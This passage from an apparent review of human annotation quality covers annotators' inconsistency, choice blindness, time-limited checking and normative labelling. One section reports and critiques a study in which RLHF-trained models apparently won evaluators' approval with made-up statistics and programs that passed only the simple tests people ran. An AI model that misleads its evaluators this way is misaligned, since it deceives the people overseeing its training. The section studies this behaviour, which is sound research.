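- They classed 14 as constructed preferences. For example, a participant gave a noncommittal reply about whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54. The reply could pass for balanced or for evasive.
- Four looked like slips in using the task. In one, the model had merely repeated the user's message, and the participant scored this 1 on one reading and 47 on another.
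- In one case, about a political statement, the participant seemed to have a real view that had not yet settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that these 44 cases cannot show how often people change their scores, because they selected the cases for having scores that differed.

The 44 cases also probably don't test stability over time. One of the repeated messages is "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." Hardly anyone would send that twice, so it is more likely that the model's two alternative replies were identical and the participant scored both on the same screen. Even if someone did send the same message in two conversations, the second rating probably followed the first within about an hour, because the whole task took 70 minutes on average.

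The other replies on the screen could also have affected the scores. Ghafouri and colleagues matched the message, the reply and the model, but not the other replies shown with that reply. A plain greeting may deserve 100 next to three irrelevant replies and 50 next to a friendlier one. Four of the nine cases the researchers describe also include scores of exactly 50. Participants could not see the numbers, so some of these scores may come from sliders left in the middle.

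The sorting is partly circular, because the researchers called a case a non-attitude largely when the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, and then reported that all 18 cases with generic content were non-attitudes. The cases also provide little evidence about values, the researchers' main concern, because only four of the 44 had value-laden content. Short greetings probably dominate because a model is more likely to produce the same text twice when the text is short.

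PRISM shows that some people give erratic scores on a slider, including for trivial replies. But people can be vague about numerical scores and still know which of two answers they prefer, so these results do not directly imply errors in preference labels.

### Sensitivity to wording

Better evidence comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered to be the same request in different words. Annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of the 281 observations and differed by more than 30 points in 16.7%. In the most extreme case, one annotator gave 100 to the first of two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the second.

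Some of these changes may be reasonable. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the reactor requests differ in emphasis. One mentions "ignoring alarms", while the other is for a plan to maximise power output, which a layperson could take for ordinary engineering. On average, annotators rated the first request 15 points higher. The theory of constructed preferences predicts such a difference when wording draws attention to danger, but it could also arise because annotators understood one request better.

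### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency lowers harm ratings. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. If this difference reflects error, the error is systematic, and a model trained on the labels will learn to treat harmful requests too leniently.

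This result is based on a different measure of inconsistency. For each annotator, the researchers calculated the variance of their ratings across all requests on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm. They divided this by the variance expected if they grouped that annotator's ratings at random. A ratio near 1 means that ratings within a theme vary about as much as ratings of unrelated requests.

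The measure compares an annotator's ratings of different requests within a theme, rather than repeated ratings of the same request. Suppose a strict annotator rates five increasingly serious requests 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, and a milder one rates them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Both put the requests in a sensible order. But the variance is 14 for the strict annotator and 800 for the milder one, so if both have the same variance under random grouping, the milder one appears 57 times as inconsistent. The upper limit of the scale compresses strict annotators' ratings, which could produce much of the correlation even if no annotator were unsure.

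The choice of annotators affected the verdicts. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote on whether the rating was above 50. Drawing only from the steadier half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less steady half changed it on 11. The researchers say that removing the less steady annotators changes 18.6% of verdicts, but they seem to have added the two counts together, since 17 out of about 150 requests would be 11%. Whichever figure is right, a developer who filters annotators by this measure would end up with a stricter standard of harm, and the data don't show that this standard is more accurate.

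### Tests that repeated the question on purpose

Two small studies from 2026 were designed to have people judge the same items more than once. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously put to ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on stored information about the person, and the other did not. Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

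When annotators judged the 75 pairs a second time, they preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs (74%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (59%) where they had called it "slightly better". The researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable to use and tested their reward model only on the strong ones.

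This is the most direct of the repeat tests, because the participants made the same kind of judgment that developers collect. The material also favoured stable preferences, since people were judging answers to their own questions and an AI model had picked out pairs with large differences. Yet about a third of the preferences had changed three days later. Not all of these changes were reversals, since participants could also move to "about the same". The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the direction the theories predict, but with 46 and 29 cases from only ten people it could easily be due to chance.

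*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators were much more consistent. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of AI answers from 1 to 5, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, every annotator saw three pairs a second time, with the two answers swapped and at least 12 other items in between.

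| What annotators rated | Same rating on repeat | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Similarity of form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Similarity of meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

No rating changed by more than one point. Random ratings would stay within one point only about half the time, so the annotators were not guessing. However, they may have remembered some of their answers. They completed about 80 items an hour, so 12 items took roughly nine minutes. The instructions also told them to judge only how alike the answers were, not which was better, so they did not have to weigh warmth against accuracy.

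The two studies therefore conflict less than their results suggest. They used different delays and tasks, and they measured stability differently. If an annotator moves from "A slightly better" to "about the same", which is one point on a five-point scale, Qiu and colleagues would count that as a small change, while *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* counts it as a failure to repeat the preference.

### What repeats reveal about disagreement

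An annotator can have a real preference and still choose differently when asked again. Suppose someone picks A over B 71% of the time, independently on each occasion, with no option to call a tie. The chance of making the same choice twice is 0.71² + 0.29², or about 59%. That is only slightly above the 50% expected from coin tossing, although the preference would show over many repeats.

The same calculation applies to two people who share that leaning: they will agree 59% of the time. An agreement rate like the 63% in HH-RLHF could therefore arise among people with no lasting difference of opinion, or among people who always answer consistently but want different things.

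A developer can separate these possibilities by comparing how often people agree with themselves and with one another on the same items. The study by Qiu and colleagues allows a rough comparison. When annotators rated similarity in meaning, their repeated ratings were always within one point of their first, but two different annotators were that close only 81.5% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha between annotators was 0.33 for meaning, even though annotators repeated their exact rating most often on that question. People seem to have understood "similar in meaning" in different ways and applied their own understanding consistently, at least for a few minutes.

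That supports Zhang and colleagues' view that some disagreement is real. But they have no repeated judgments from MultiPref or HelpSteer2 annotators, so they cannot say how much of the 39% and 24% would remain if each annotator judged the pairs several times.

### Defending an answer one did not choose

Wu tested whether annotators notice when someone misrepresents their choice to them. The method comes from research on choice blindness, in which experimenters secretly swap what a person chose for the alternative. In the original experiments, people picked the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while looking at the face they had rejected. They noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time.

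In Wu's version, 50 people recruited online read a conversation, chose the better of two AI answers, and explained their choice on the next page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer under a heading that labeled it as the one they had chosen. The page left out the other answer and the A and B labels.

Participants did not report 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer instead, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

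Some participants noticed more than they reported. Wu found signs of awareness in 40% of them, and nine who later described the swaps had not objected to any. Some explanations also fitted the original answer better than the swapped one. Wu argues that unreported awareness makes no practical difference, because annotation platforms record only what people click.

But participants made their choices before the swap, so a developer collecting labels would have recorded them correctly. The 91% measures how often people did not challenge a false account of their choice. It does not measure how many labels are unstable, because Wu did not ask anyone to choose between the same answers again. Someone may forget which of two similar answers they picked and still pick the same one on a second reading.

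The experiment gives developers a reason to distrust written explanations. Annotators wrote explanations of similar length, in similar time, for swapped and genuine choices. An annotator's explanation may therefore describe merits they found in the answer shown to them after they chose, and a developer who reads it to check a label could approve a mistaken label.

Familiarity also seems to matter here. Wu cites earlier work in which people noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the answers concerned their own moral and political attitudes. Converse found that people gave steadier answers on issues they cared about. Most annotators have no such attachment to either of the chatbot replies they compare.

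### Which items get stable answers

Annotators are most consistent when an item is extreme or the difference is obvious. When Qiu and colleagues included pairs of identical answers, annotators gave them the top similarity rating in 46 of 48 cases. In PluriHarms, annotators rated two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives had studied, and both averaged 6. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 89% of the time and more than 30 points apart 5% of the time.

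Answers become less consistent when the annotator has to interpret the request or needs technical knowledge. Two PluriHarms requests asked how to reverse-engineer an app to find security weaknesses, one for a "security researcher" and the other from a student of penetration testing (attacking a system to test its defences). Only 63% of annotators gave the two requests ratings within 15 points of each other, and 22% gave ratings more than 30 points apart. For the reactor requests, the figures were 58% and 24%.

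The two technical pairs affect training differently. On the security requests, people's answers shifted in both directions and the averages stayed within about a point of each other, which is consistent with random error. On the reactor requests, the whole group's answers shifted in the same direction, so any error there is systematic.

Annotators agree more easily on visible features than on content. In the similarity study, alpha between annotators was 0.61 for form, almost twice the figure for meaning. People can quickly see whether two answers both use headings and lists. They may still disagree about whether headings make an answer better, and layout is one of the most common causes of disagreement in the table from Zhang and colleagues.

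Consistency also seems to depend more on the item than on the person. Ghafouri and colleagues found that their inconsistency ratio varied over four times as much between harm themes as between annotators. Age, education, income and political views predicted almost none of the variation. The ratio is a flawed measure of indecision, but the result suggests that developers will gain little by screening out certain kinds of people, and more by identifying the items that make most annotators waver.

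Strong preferences are probably more stable than slight ones, although the direct evidence comes from ten people. No study here varied answer length while repeating the same comparison, and Kirk and colleagues instructed the models in PRISM to keep replies to 50 words or fewer. It is therefore unknown how often annotators would repeat a choice between two five-paragraph answers about warfarin. They might repeat it every time and still be wrong if they miss the dangerous sentence on each reading.

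## Whether annotators can check complex answers in the time they have

To measure how often annotators are wrong, researchers need items with known answers. They also need to give participants about as much time as an annotator might get, since almost anyone does better with more time and reference material. Experiments of this kind now cover reading, programming, scientific claims and messages to patients.

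### When judging is easier than producing

Human feedback relies on people being able to judge answers they could not have written. This is often reasonable. Solving a sudoku, for example, may take half an hour, but checking a finished grid takes a couple of minutes, because the checker knows from the rules exactly where to look and each look is quick.

An annotator may be able to reject an answer because of one false sentence, but has to check every claim that matters before approving it. Checking can also take as much reading and knowledge as writing the answer did. To confirm a one-paragraph answer about a long story, an annotator has to read the story. A program that works on the ordinary inputs an annotator tries may still fail on a rare one. A layperson may find a false claim about control theory as plausible as a true one.

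Models now also do work that takes people far longer than an annotator could spend on one item. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours. If an annotator spends ten minutes checking the result, that is about 1% of 16 hours.

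Verifying research can be nearly as slow as doing it. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studied reports that AI systems wrote after searching the scientific literature. The researchers found that an expert can need hours to verify one difficult claim, and a report may contain hundreds. They and their experts spent over 400 hours checking 944 claims, some several times, which is about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, an answer with thirty claims would take more than twelve hours to check.

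Even experts do not always save time by starting from a model's draft. Some medical software drafts replies to patients' messages for a doctor to correct and send. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that researchers at Dartmouth compared AI drafts with real correspondence from 146,000 conversations and inferred from the differences that the drafts often create more editing work than they save. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real-world trials edited nearly all the drafts they used, and that time savings were inconsistent. However, repairing a draft takes more work than choosing the better of two, so these results are better evidence about the effort of checking an answer thoroughly than about the effort of giving a preference label.

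### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people judge model outputs correctly under a time limit. People judged outputs from before and after RLHF to test whether the training makes a model more convincing without making it more accurate.

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts that average roughly 3,700 words (about 5,000 tokens). For each question, a model chose one of two answers and argued for it. Evaluators saw the text, the question, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Reading an average text at 250 words a minute would take about 15 minutes, so they had to skim. The correct answers came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit.

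The programming task used problems from the APPS collection. Evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all the tests that come with the problem, 34 on average.

The evaluators were probably better than a general pool of annotators. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and the 10 programmers were students with experience in Python. The researchers first hired 45 readers and 20 programmers, then dropped those who did badly or worked carelessly in training. Evaluators also earned more for correct judgments, with readers receiving $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one.

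For the reading task, the study used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers. The table gives the results for each.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| All judgments that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
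| All judgments that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The first row bears most directly on human limits. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so the readers did only 7 to 9 percentage points better than chance. The programmers were wrong less often, 31% of the time, but only about 35% of the model's programs were correct. Someone who rejected every program unread would therefore have been wrong about 35% of the time, not much more than the programmers were.

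Some of these errors may reflect doubt, because the study counted "I'm not sure" as a rejection, which was an error whenever the output was correct. Doubt did not inflate the approval rates in the lower half of the table, because the study counted an approval only when the evaluator was at least 75% confident. Even before RLHF, readers approved more than 40% of the wrong answers.

After RLHF, approval of wrong outputs rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task with the task-specific reward, and by 18.3 points on the programming task. Overall, evaluators on that reading task were now wrong more often than chance, which points to systematic error. If five evaluators err independently and all questions are equally hard, a majority vote would raise accuracy from 57% to 63% before RLHF but lower it from 42% to 34% afterward.

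Lack of effort does not explain the change. Readers used the full three minutes on answers from before and after RLHF. Programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the readers and for 90% of the programmers.

Wen and colleagues also read the evaluators' explanations. Before RLHF, the model sometimes argued for one answer and then for the other, which evaluators noticed. After RLHF, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case, an evaluator agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. In another, an evaluator wrote four tests for a program, saw it pass them all and was 100% sure it was correct, although the program passed only 26.8% of the official tests.

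The training had encouraged such programs. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest official tests. A program could earn the full reward by working only on simple inputs, the kind that people checked.

### The dispute over the training

Wen and colleagues presented the effect as a consequence of ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and disagreed in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR.

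In the reading task, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but never the story. It could therefore score an argument on its resemblance to arguments that people had favoured, but not on its truth. The language model received only a small part of each story, because the code cut it off after about 480 tokens. The critics used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as a judge, and it classed 86–88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to settle the question. Without that information, a model can do little better than guess, and training will then reward it for making its guesses persuasive.

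Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both models the full story, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, although the training curves in their appendix run from 36% to 70%. When they kept the new model but withheld the same information as in the original study, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the programming experiment, but found that its code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that this limit may have pushed the model towards dense code that people find hard to read.

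According to the critics, the original authors replied that the missing information was part of the design, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. The first author added that human judges in an earlier experiment had not seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help judging whether an argument was correct, and that the original paper never mentions the restrictions. The original authors also argue that cutting off long inputs is common in popular training software, and they stand by their claim.

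The critics have the better case on what caused the change. A developer who wants correct answers would normally give the model the text it is asked about, and doing so made the model more accurate in the one setting the critics tested. Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose far less when training rewarded actual correctness. The experiment therefore does not establish that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. The critics still think that training a model to win people's approval clearly gives it an incentive to mislead them.

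The evidence about the evaluators still holds. The critics did not rerun the human study, and the faults they found concern the models' input, whereas the evaluators could read the story. The error rates of 31–43% come from outputs produced without RLHF. The later figures also remain a valid measure of how often people short of time approve a wrong answer backed by a persuasive argument, whatever made it persuasive.

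The study cannot show how much of the error was due to haste, because every evaluator in a given task had the same time limit. People without a limit could evidently answer the questions, since they supplied the correct answers, but no one knows how accurate the evaluators would have been with six minutes or thirty.

### How often experts catch an error

In the study by Huang and colleagues, annotators still made errors even with more time and knowledge. They were PhD students who had published in the field they were checking, such as public health or environmental engineering. The students wrote the research questions themselves. Each then chose the three AI-written reports they felt most confident checking and judged selected claims from each report.

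About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests. The researchers altered 120 sentences to introduce an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a misattributed source, and included 23 true claims that were easy to confirm. The students knew they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly, despite reporting high confidence.

In most of their mistakes, the students accepted an unsupported claim. Someone who called every test claim unsupported would have scored 84%. If the scoring distinguished only supported claims from unsupported ones, the students caught between about 53% of the planted errors (if they judged all the true claims correctly) and 73% (if they judged none correctly). Their trust was understandable, since 73% of the ordinary claims were supported, but it meant there was a good chance they would miss a false sentence in a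 mostly sound report.

About a month after the main annotation, the researchers showed the students the test claims and explained how they had made them. The students then accepted the intended answer 99.3% of the time. Finding the faulty sentence seems to have been much harder for them than understanding why it was wrong.

A pilot for the same study suggests that annotators' expertise is narrow. Those who specialised in reinforcement learning for language models were often slower and less accurate when they checked a report on how such models retrieve documents. Second annotators from a slightly different speciality often deferred to the first, which increased agreement without making the labels more accurate. Annotators also became less attentive during long sessions.

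Doctors missed even more errors in a simulation of their ordinary work. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) describes an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained a factual error or a potentially harmful omission, and 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to adequately correct each one. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply that contained an error. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

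Physicians sent only 35–45% of the faulty drafts unchanged, so some of them edited a draft without fixing its fault. An edit or a long time spent on the page is therefore weak evidence that someone has checked the content.

Reviewers catch large errors more often than small ones, but they can still miss many of the large ones. *EduPanel* (2026) had experts review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 29% of the errors that were 2 points off and 55% of those that were 4 points off, the largest in the study. Overall, they caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings, so they could clearly tell good ratings from bad ones.

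In other settings, people catch most errors. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports on six physicians who completed notes that a model had drafted. One of the 50 drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied, and all but the least experienced physician removed the error. *For the record*, a review of automatic note-taking in healthcare, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

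These checkers could compare the text with something definite, such as the patient's record or what the speaker had said. An annotator can usually do the same when an answer summarises a short document or contradicts common knowledge, but usually not when it gives advice about a drug. According to the same review, omissions may be especially hard to catch because the checker has to think of what should be there.

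A preference task might make some errors easier to find than they were in these experiments. The two warfarin answers contradict each other on doubling the dose, so an annotator who noticed this would know which claim to check, but would still need the time and willingness to check it. None of these experiments used pairs of that kind.

That willingness may be limited where finding an error creates work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators who checked labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors when this saved them effort. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The tendency fits the theory of satisficing, but it is too small to account for the much larger failures among doctors and doctoral students.

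### What people go by when they cannot check

Annotators who cannot check the answers still have to choose between them. Researchers have found that people's preferences correlate with an answer's length, layout and tone. Showing that these features mislead people is harder, because a longer answer may contain more useful detail and headings can make an answer easier to follow.

For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated outputs at several levels of quality, and the better output in a pair was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Annotators who always chose the longer output would have been right almost every time, but people chose the better one in only 66.9% of comparisons, so they were not relying on length alone. In a follow-up, 12 annotators made 300 judgments, judging pairs again after the researchers had reversed the difference in length. The researchers acknowledge that their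 analysis cannot separate a bias towards length from a response to real quality.

Larger preference datasets also show this pattern. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research that found that length correlates positively with preference in HH-RLHF. It also cites an analysis of crowdsourced votes in which adjusting for length substantially changed the ranking of models. These are correlations, so they do not show how many people chose an answer because of its length.

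*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports experiments in which people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra text did not make the answers more accurate. Participants estimated whether an answer was right rather than choosing between two answers, but an annotator comparing answers on factual accuracy has to make a similar estimate.

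The evidence on layout is weaker. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators compared 30 pairs in which one answer used headings, bullet points and bold type. They chose that answer in 57% of their 60 verdicts, which could easily be chance. Four of the five AI judges in the same test favoured the formatted answer more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points.

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) found a clearer gap between overall preference and judgments of detail. Participants read comments that a person and an AI system had written about ableist language, and agreed with both to a similar degree when judging them sentence by sentence. But 43.9% preferred the AI's comments overall, while 23.4% preferred the person's. The researchers attribute the difference to style and structure, but they did not vary these separately, so something else about the comments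 may have mattered.

Two findings about tone seem to conflict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found no evidence that the type of explanation substantially changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy. But Wen and colleagues cite *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) as evidence that people approve flawed answers when the wording is assertive. Both can be true, because a confident tone could make people approve more answers of every kind without changing how well they know when their judgments are right.

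People also look for signs that an answer is bad. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across hallucinations, or false content that a model had made up. Of those participants, 58% said they recognised hallucinations mainly by poor content quality. This works when an answer is incoherent or contradicts common sense, but not when an otherwise sensible answer contains one wrong dose. The survey also could not count errors that participants never noticed.

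Information from outside the answer can help annotators check it, but misleading material can make them confident in a mistake. *Catch Me if You Search* (2025) found that participants detected hallucinations better when they had web search results, though it suggests that the extra reading took more mental effort. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people who checked claims without evidence were mostly guessing and rightly reported low confidence. People who were given retrieved passages or a model's explanation reported average confidence above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong. Those who took longer were hardly more accurate (the correlation was 0.099), as the drift-diffusion model would predict if they spent the extra time on the same misleading evidence.

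## Judging what a model ought to say

Researchers could count the errors in those fact-checking experiments because they knew the correct answers, which normative judgments seldom have. In the second half of the warfarin question, for example, the user asks how to get a 78-year-old mother to let someone else manage her pills. Suppose both answers now give sound advice about missed doses and differ only on this point. Answer A offers a script for persuading the mother, and answer B suggests first asking her what help she would accept. An annotator who picks A after twenty seconds may have made a mistake, depending on what the developer wants the judgment for.

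### Three roles for an annotator

Coyne describes three roles that annotators can play. In the first, which he calls extension, they apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge. They should answer as they think the designers would, and designers who disagree with a label have no reason to keep it.

In the second role, annotators give evidence about something the designers do not know. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's beliefs and preferences, such as whether people find a song lyric offensive. Designers cannot rationally ignore such evidence just because they expected something else.

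In the third role, annotators have authority, much as voters do. Their decision gives the developer a reason to follow it even if the developer thinks it is mistaken. Coyne finds it implausible that a single annotator has this authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to let them decide. He suggests this role for political controversies. For example, he thinks the public should have a say in whether a chatbot answers or declines when asked who won the 2020 US presidential election, even though the answer is a matter of fact.

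Developers have used annotators in different roles. The OpenAI researchers behind InstructGPT wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne classes this as extension. In their 2022 work on a helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowd workers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not filter the workers by agreement. Coyne reads this as a search for evidence.

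Annotators often cannot tell which role they have. InstructGPT's instructions told its annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but did not specify whose standards to apply. Coyne thinks such vague instructions may partly explain the low agreement rates in the field.

### How a hurried answer fails in each role

Suppose the annotator chose A in a hurry because the script looked practical, without taking in what B suggested.

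If the annotator is meant to judge as the designers would, choosing A is a mistake when the designers would have chosen B. For example, the annotator may have forgotten that the guidelines tell the model to respect the wishes of people outside the conversation. This kind of mistake is the easiest to fix, because a designer can read the pair and correct the label.

If the annotator is giving evidence about a fact, that fact might be whether pressing a forgetful parent to hand over her pills leads to better care. There may be a true answer that neither the annotator nor the designer knows. Older patients and their caregivers may know more than either. Coyne argues that outsiders often cannot foresee how a decision will harm those it affects, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social situation affects what they can know.

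If the developer wants to know what the community thinks, annotators have to estimate other people's views, and hurried annotators may report their own instead. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, cite research that people often overestimate how widely others share their opinions. They also analysed data in which 100 US crowd workers had estimated what share of people would agree with short moral rules, taken from sources such as advice columns and online confessions. Fifty workers judged each of 400 rules, choosing among five ranges from under 1% to over 90%. They agreed no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha = −0.032).

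That result is only limited evidence against the estimates. Alpha can be near zero even when everyone gives much the same estimate for every rule. The average of fifty estimates might also be accurate even if most individuals are wrong, and Galarnyk and colleagues did not compare the estimates with a poll. But the result gives no reason to trust a single annotator's guess about what other people think.

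If annotators have authority over what a model ought to say, the developer wants their own verdict, so there is no outside answer for them to get wrong. But an annotator who never noticed B's suggestion has not given a verdict on it, even though the developer counts the label as a vote.

Guessing also does more damage in some roles than in others. Imagine that 70% of the public would prefer B after reading both answers properly, and that 40% of a representative group of annotators guess. B then receives 62% of the labels (0.6 × 70% plus 0.4 × 50%). A majority vote still favours B, so a developer who treats the group as a legislature gets the right result. A developer who wants to measure public opinion gets a figure that is 8 percentage points too low. Collecting more labels does not help, because random guesses systematically pull the measured share towards 50%. Guessing therefore does the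 most harm when the aim is to measure a community's preferences, for which Coyne recommends keeping the percentage instead of the majority verdict.

### Asking about features or about rules

A developer might try to avoid normative judgments by asking annotators only about facts. For example, if company policy forbids personal medical advice, annotators could mark the answers that contain it, and a program could reject those answers. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether this method gives the same verdicts as asking people directly whether something breaks a rule.

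The researchers invented a dress code, a school meal policy, rules about dogs in apartment buildings, and guidelines for an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, the researchers collected 40 judgments on each of 2,000 pictures or short texts. Twenty of the judgments came from people who said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers recorded a violation if a person reported any of the three. The other twenty came from people who read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected the features that justified their answer.

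Judgments of features produced more violations, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and forum comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs.

The gap also tended to be larger for contested items. The two methods produced significantly different verdicts for 38% of all meals, but for 63% of meals on which at least 20% of the feature-based verdicts disagreed. Only 3.5% of all forum comments received significantly different verdicts, which is no more than chance could produce at the researchers' significance threshold, so the evidence of a difference for comments comes from the averages.

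Some of the gap may arise because people have three chances to make a mistake on each item. If they wrongly report each absent feature 5% of the time, they will record violations for 14% of harmless items. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because people who had not seen the rule reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than people who had. That comparison is imperfect, since someone who had just decided an item didn't break the rule had little reason to select any features. But in a check on part of the data, the order in which people gave their verdict and judged the features made no significant difference.

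The researchers also told people the purpose of the exercise, for instance that the clothes should suit an office or school, but the gap remained. They suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a verdict could do harm, whereas describing a skirt as short harms nobody. If so, neither group was making errors, and the researchers leave open which method is better.

The choice of method affected models trained on the labels. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set and tested how well they predicted people's direct verdicts on new items. Classifiers trained on feature judgments were less accurate and more likely to predict violations where people saw none. The loss in accuracy was equivalent to corrupting 20–40% of the training labels or discarding 50–95% of the data, so a developer who asks the wrong question can lose as much as one who collects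 far too little data. However, models can be expected to do better when the training and test questions match, and the result does not prove that direct verdicts are right.

These tasks were short and needed no special knowledge, so the gap is unlikely to come from mental overload. Careful annotators would probably also answer "Does this contain medical advice?" and "Does this break the rule against medical advice?" differently. In harder cases, the two kinds of judgment may also influence each other. Balagopalan and colleagues cite experiments by Keith Holyoak and others in which people weighing complex, ambiguous evidence came to see the facts as supporting the verdict they were leaning towards. An annotator who starts to prefer one answer may likewise judge the factual claims in the rest of it less strictly.

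### Moral judgment under time pressure and load

The most direct experiments on whether haste changes moral judgment use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several others. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but not of pushing the stranger.

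The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the difference with a dual-process theory, in which a fast emotional reaction tends to make people reject harming the one person, while slower reasoning tends to lead them to save the larger number. If he is right, hurried or distracted people should be less willing to sacrifice one person for five.

Greene and colleagues tested this in 2008 with 82 people, who read dilemmas on a screen while watching a stream of digits for the number 5. Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016), in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, report that the distraction did not change people's judgments. It slowed them by 0.75 seconds when they approved of the sacrifice, but not when they rejected it. In 2011, Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig ran two experiments, one with a time limit (67 people) and one with instructions to answer quickly (80 people). Those who hurried approved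 of fewer sacrifices, but only in dilemmas like the footbridge, where the harm requires physical force.

Tinghög and colleagues ran much larger experiments. In the first, 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States judged four dilemmas. Half had to answer each one within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait at least that long. In the second, 311 Swedish students judged the dilemmas after an easy or a tiring attention task. Most of them also had to remember numbers, which had seven digits in the group under load. The table shows the share who approved of the sacrifice.

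| Dilemma | Time limit | Forced wait | Under load | Little or no load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes (diverting poisonous gas in a hospital) | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat (throwing someone overboard) | 46% | 51% | 73% or 23% | 70% or 18% |
| All four | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

(The students read one of two versions of the lifeboat dilemma.)

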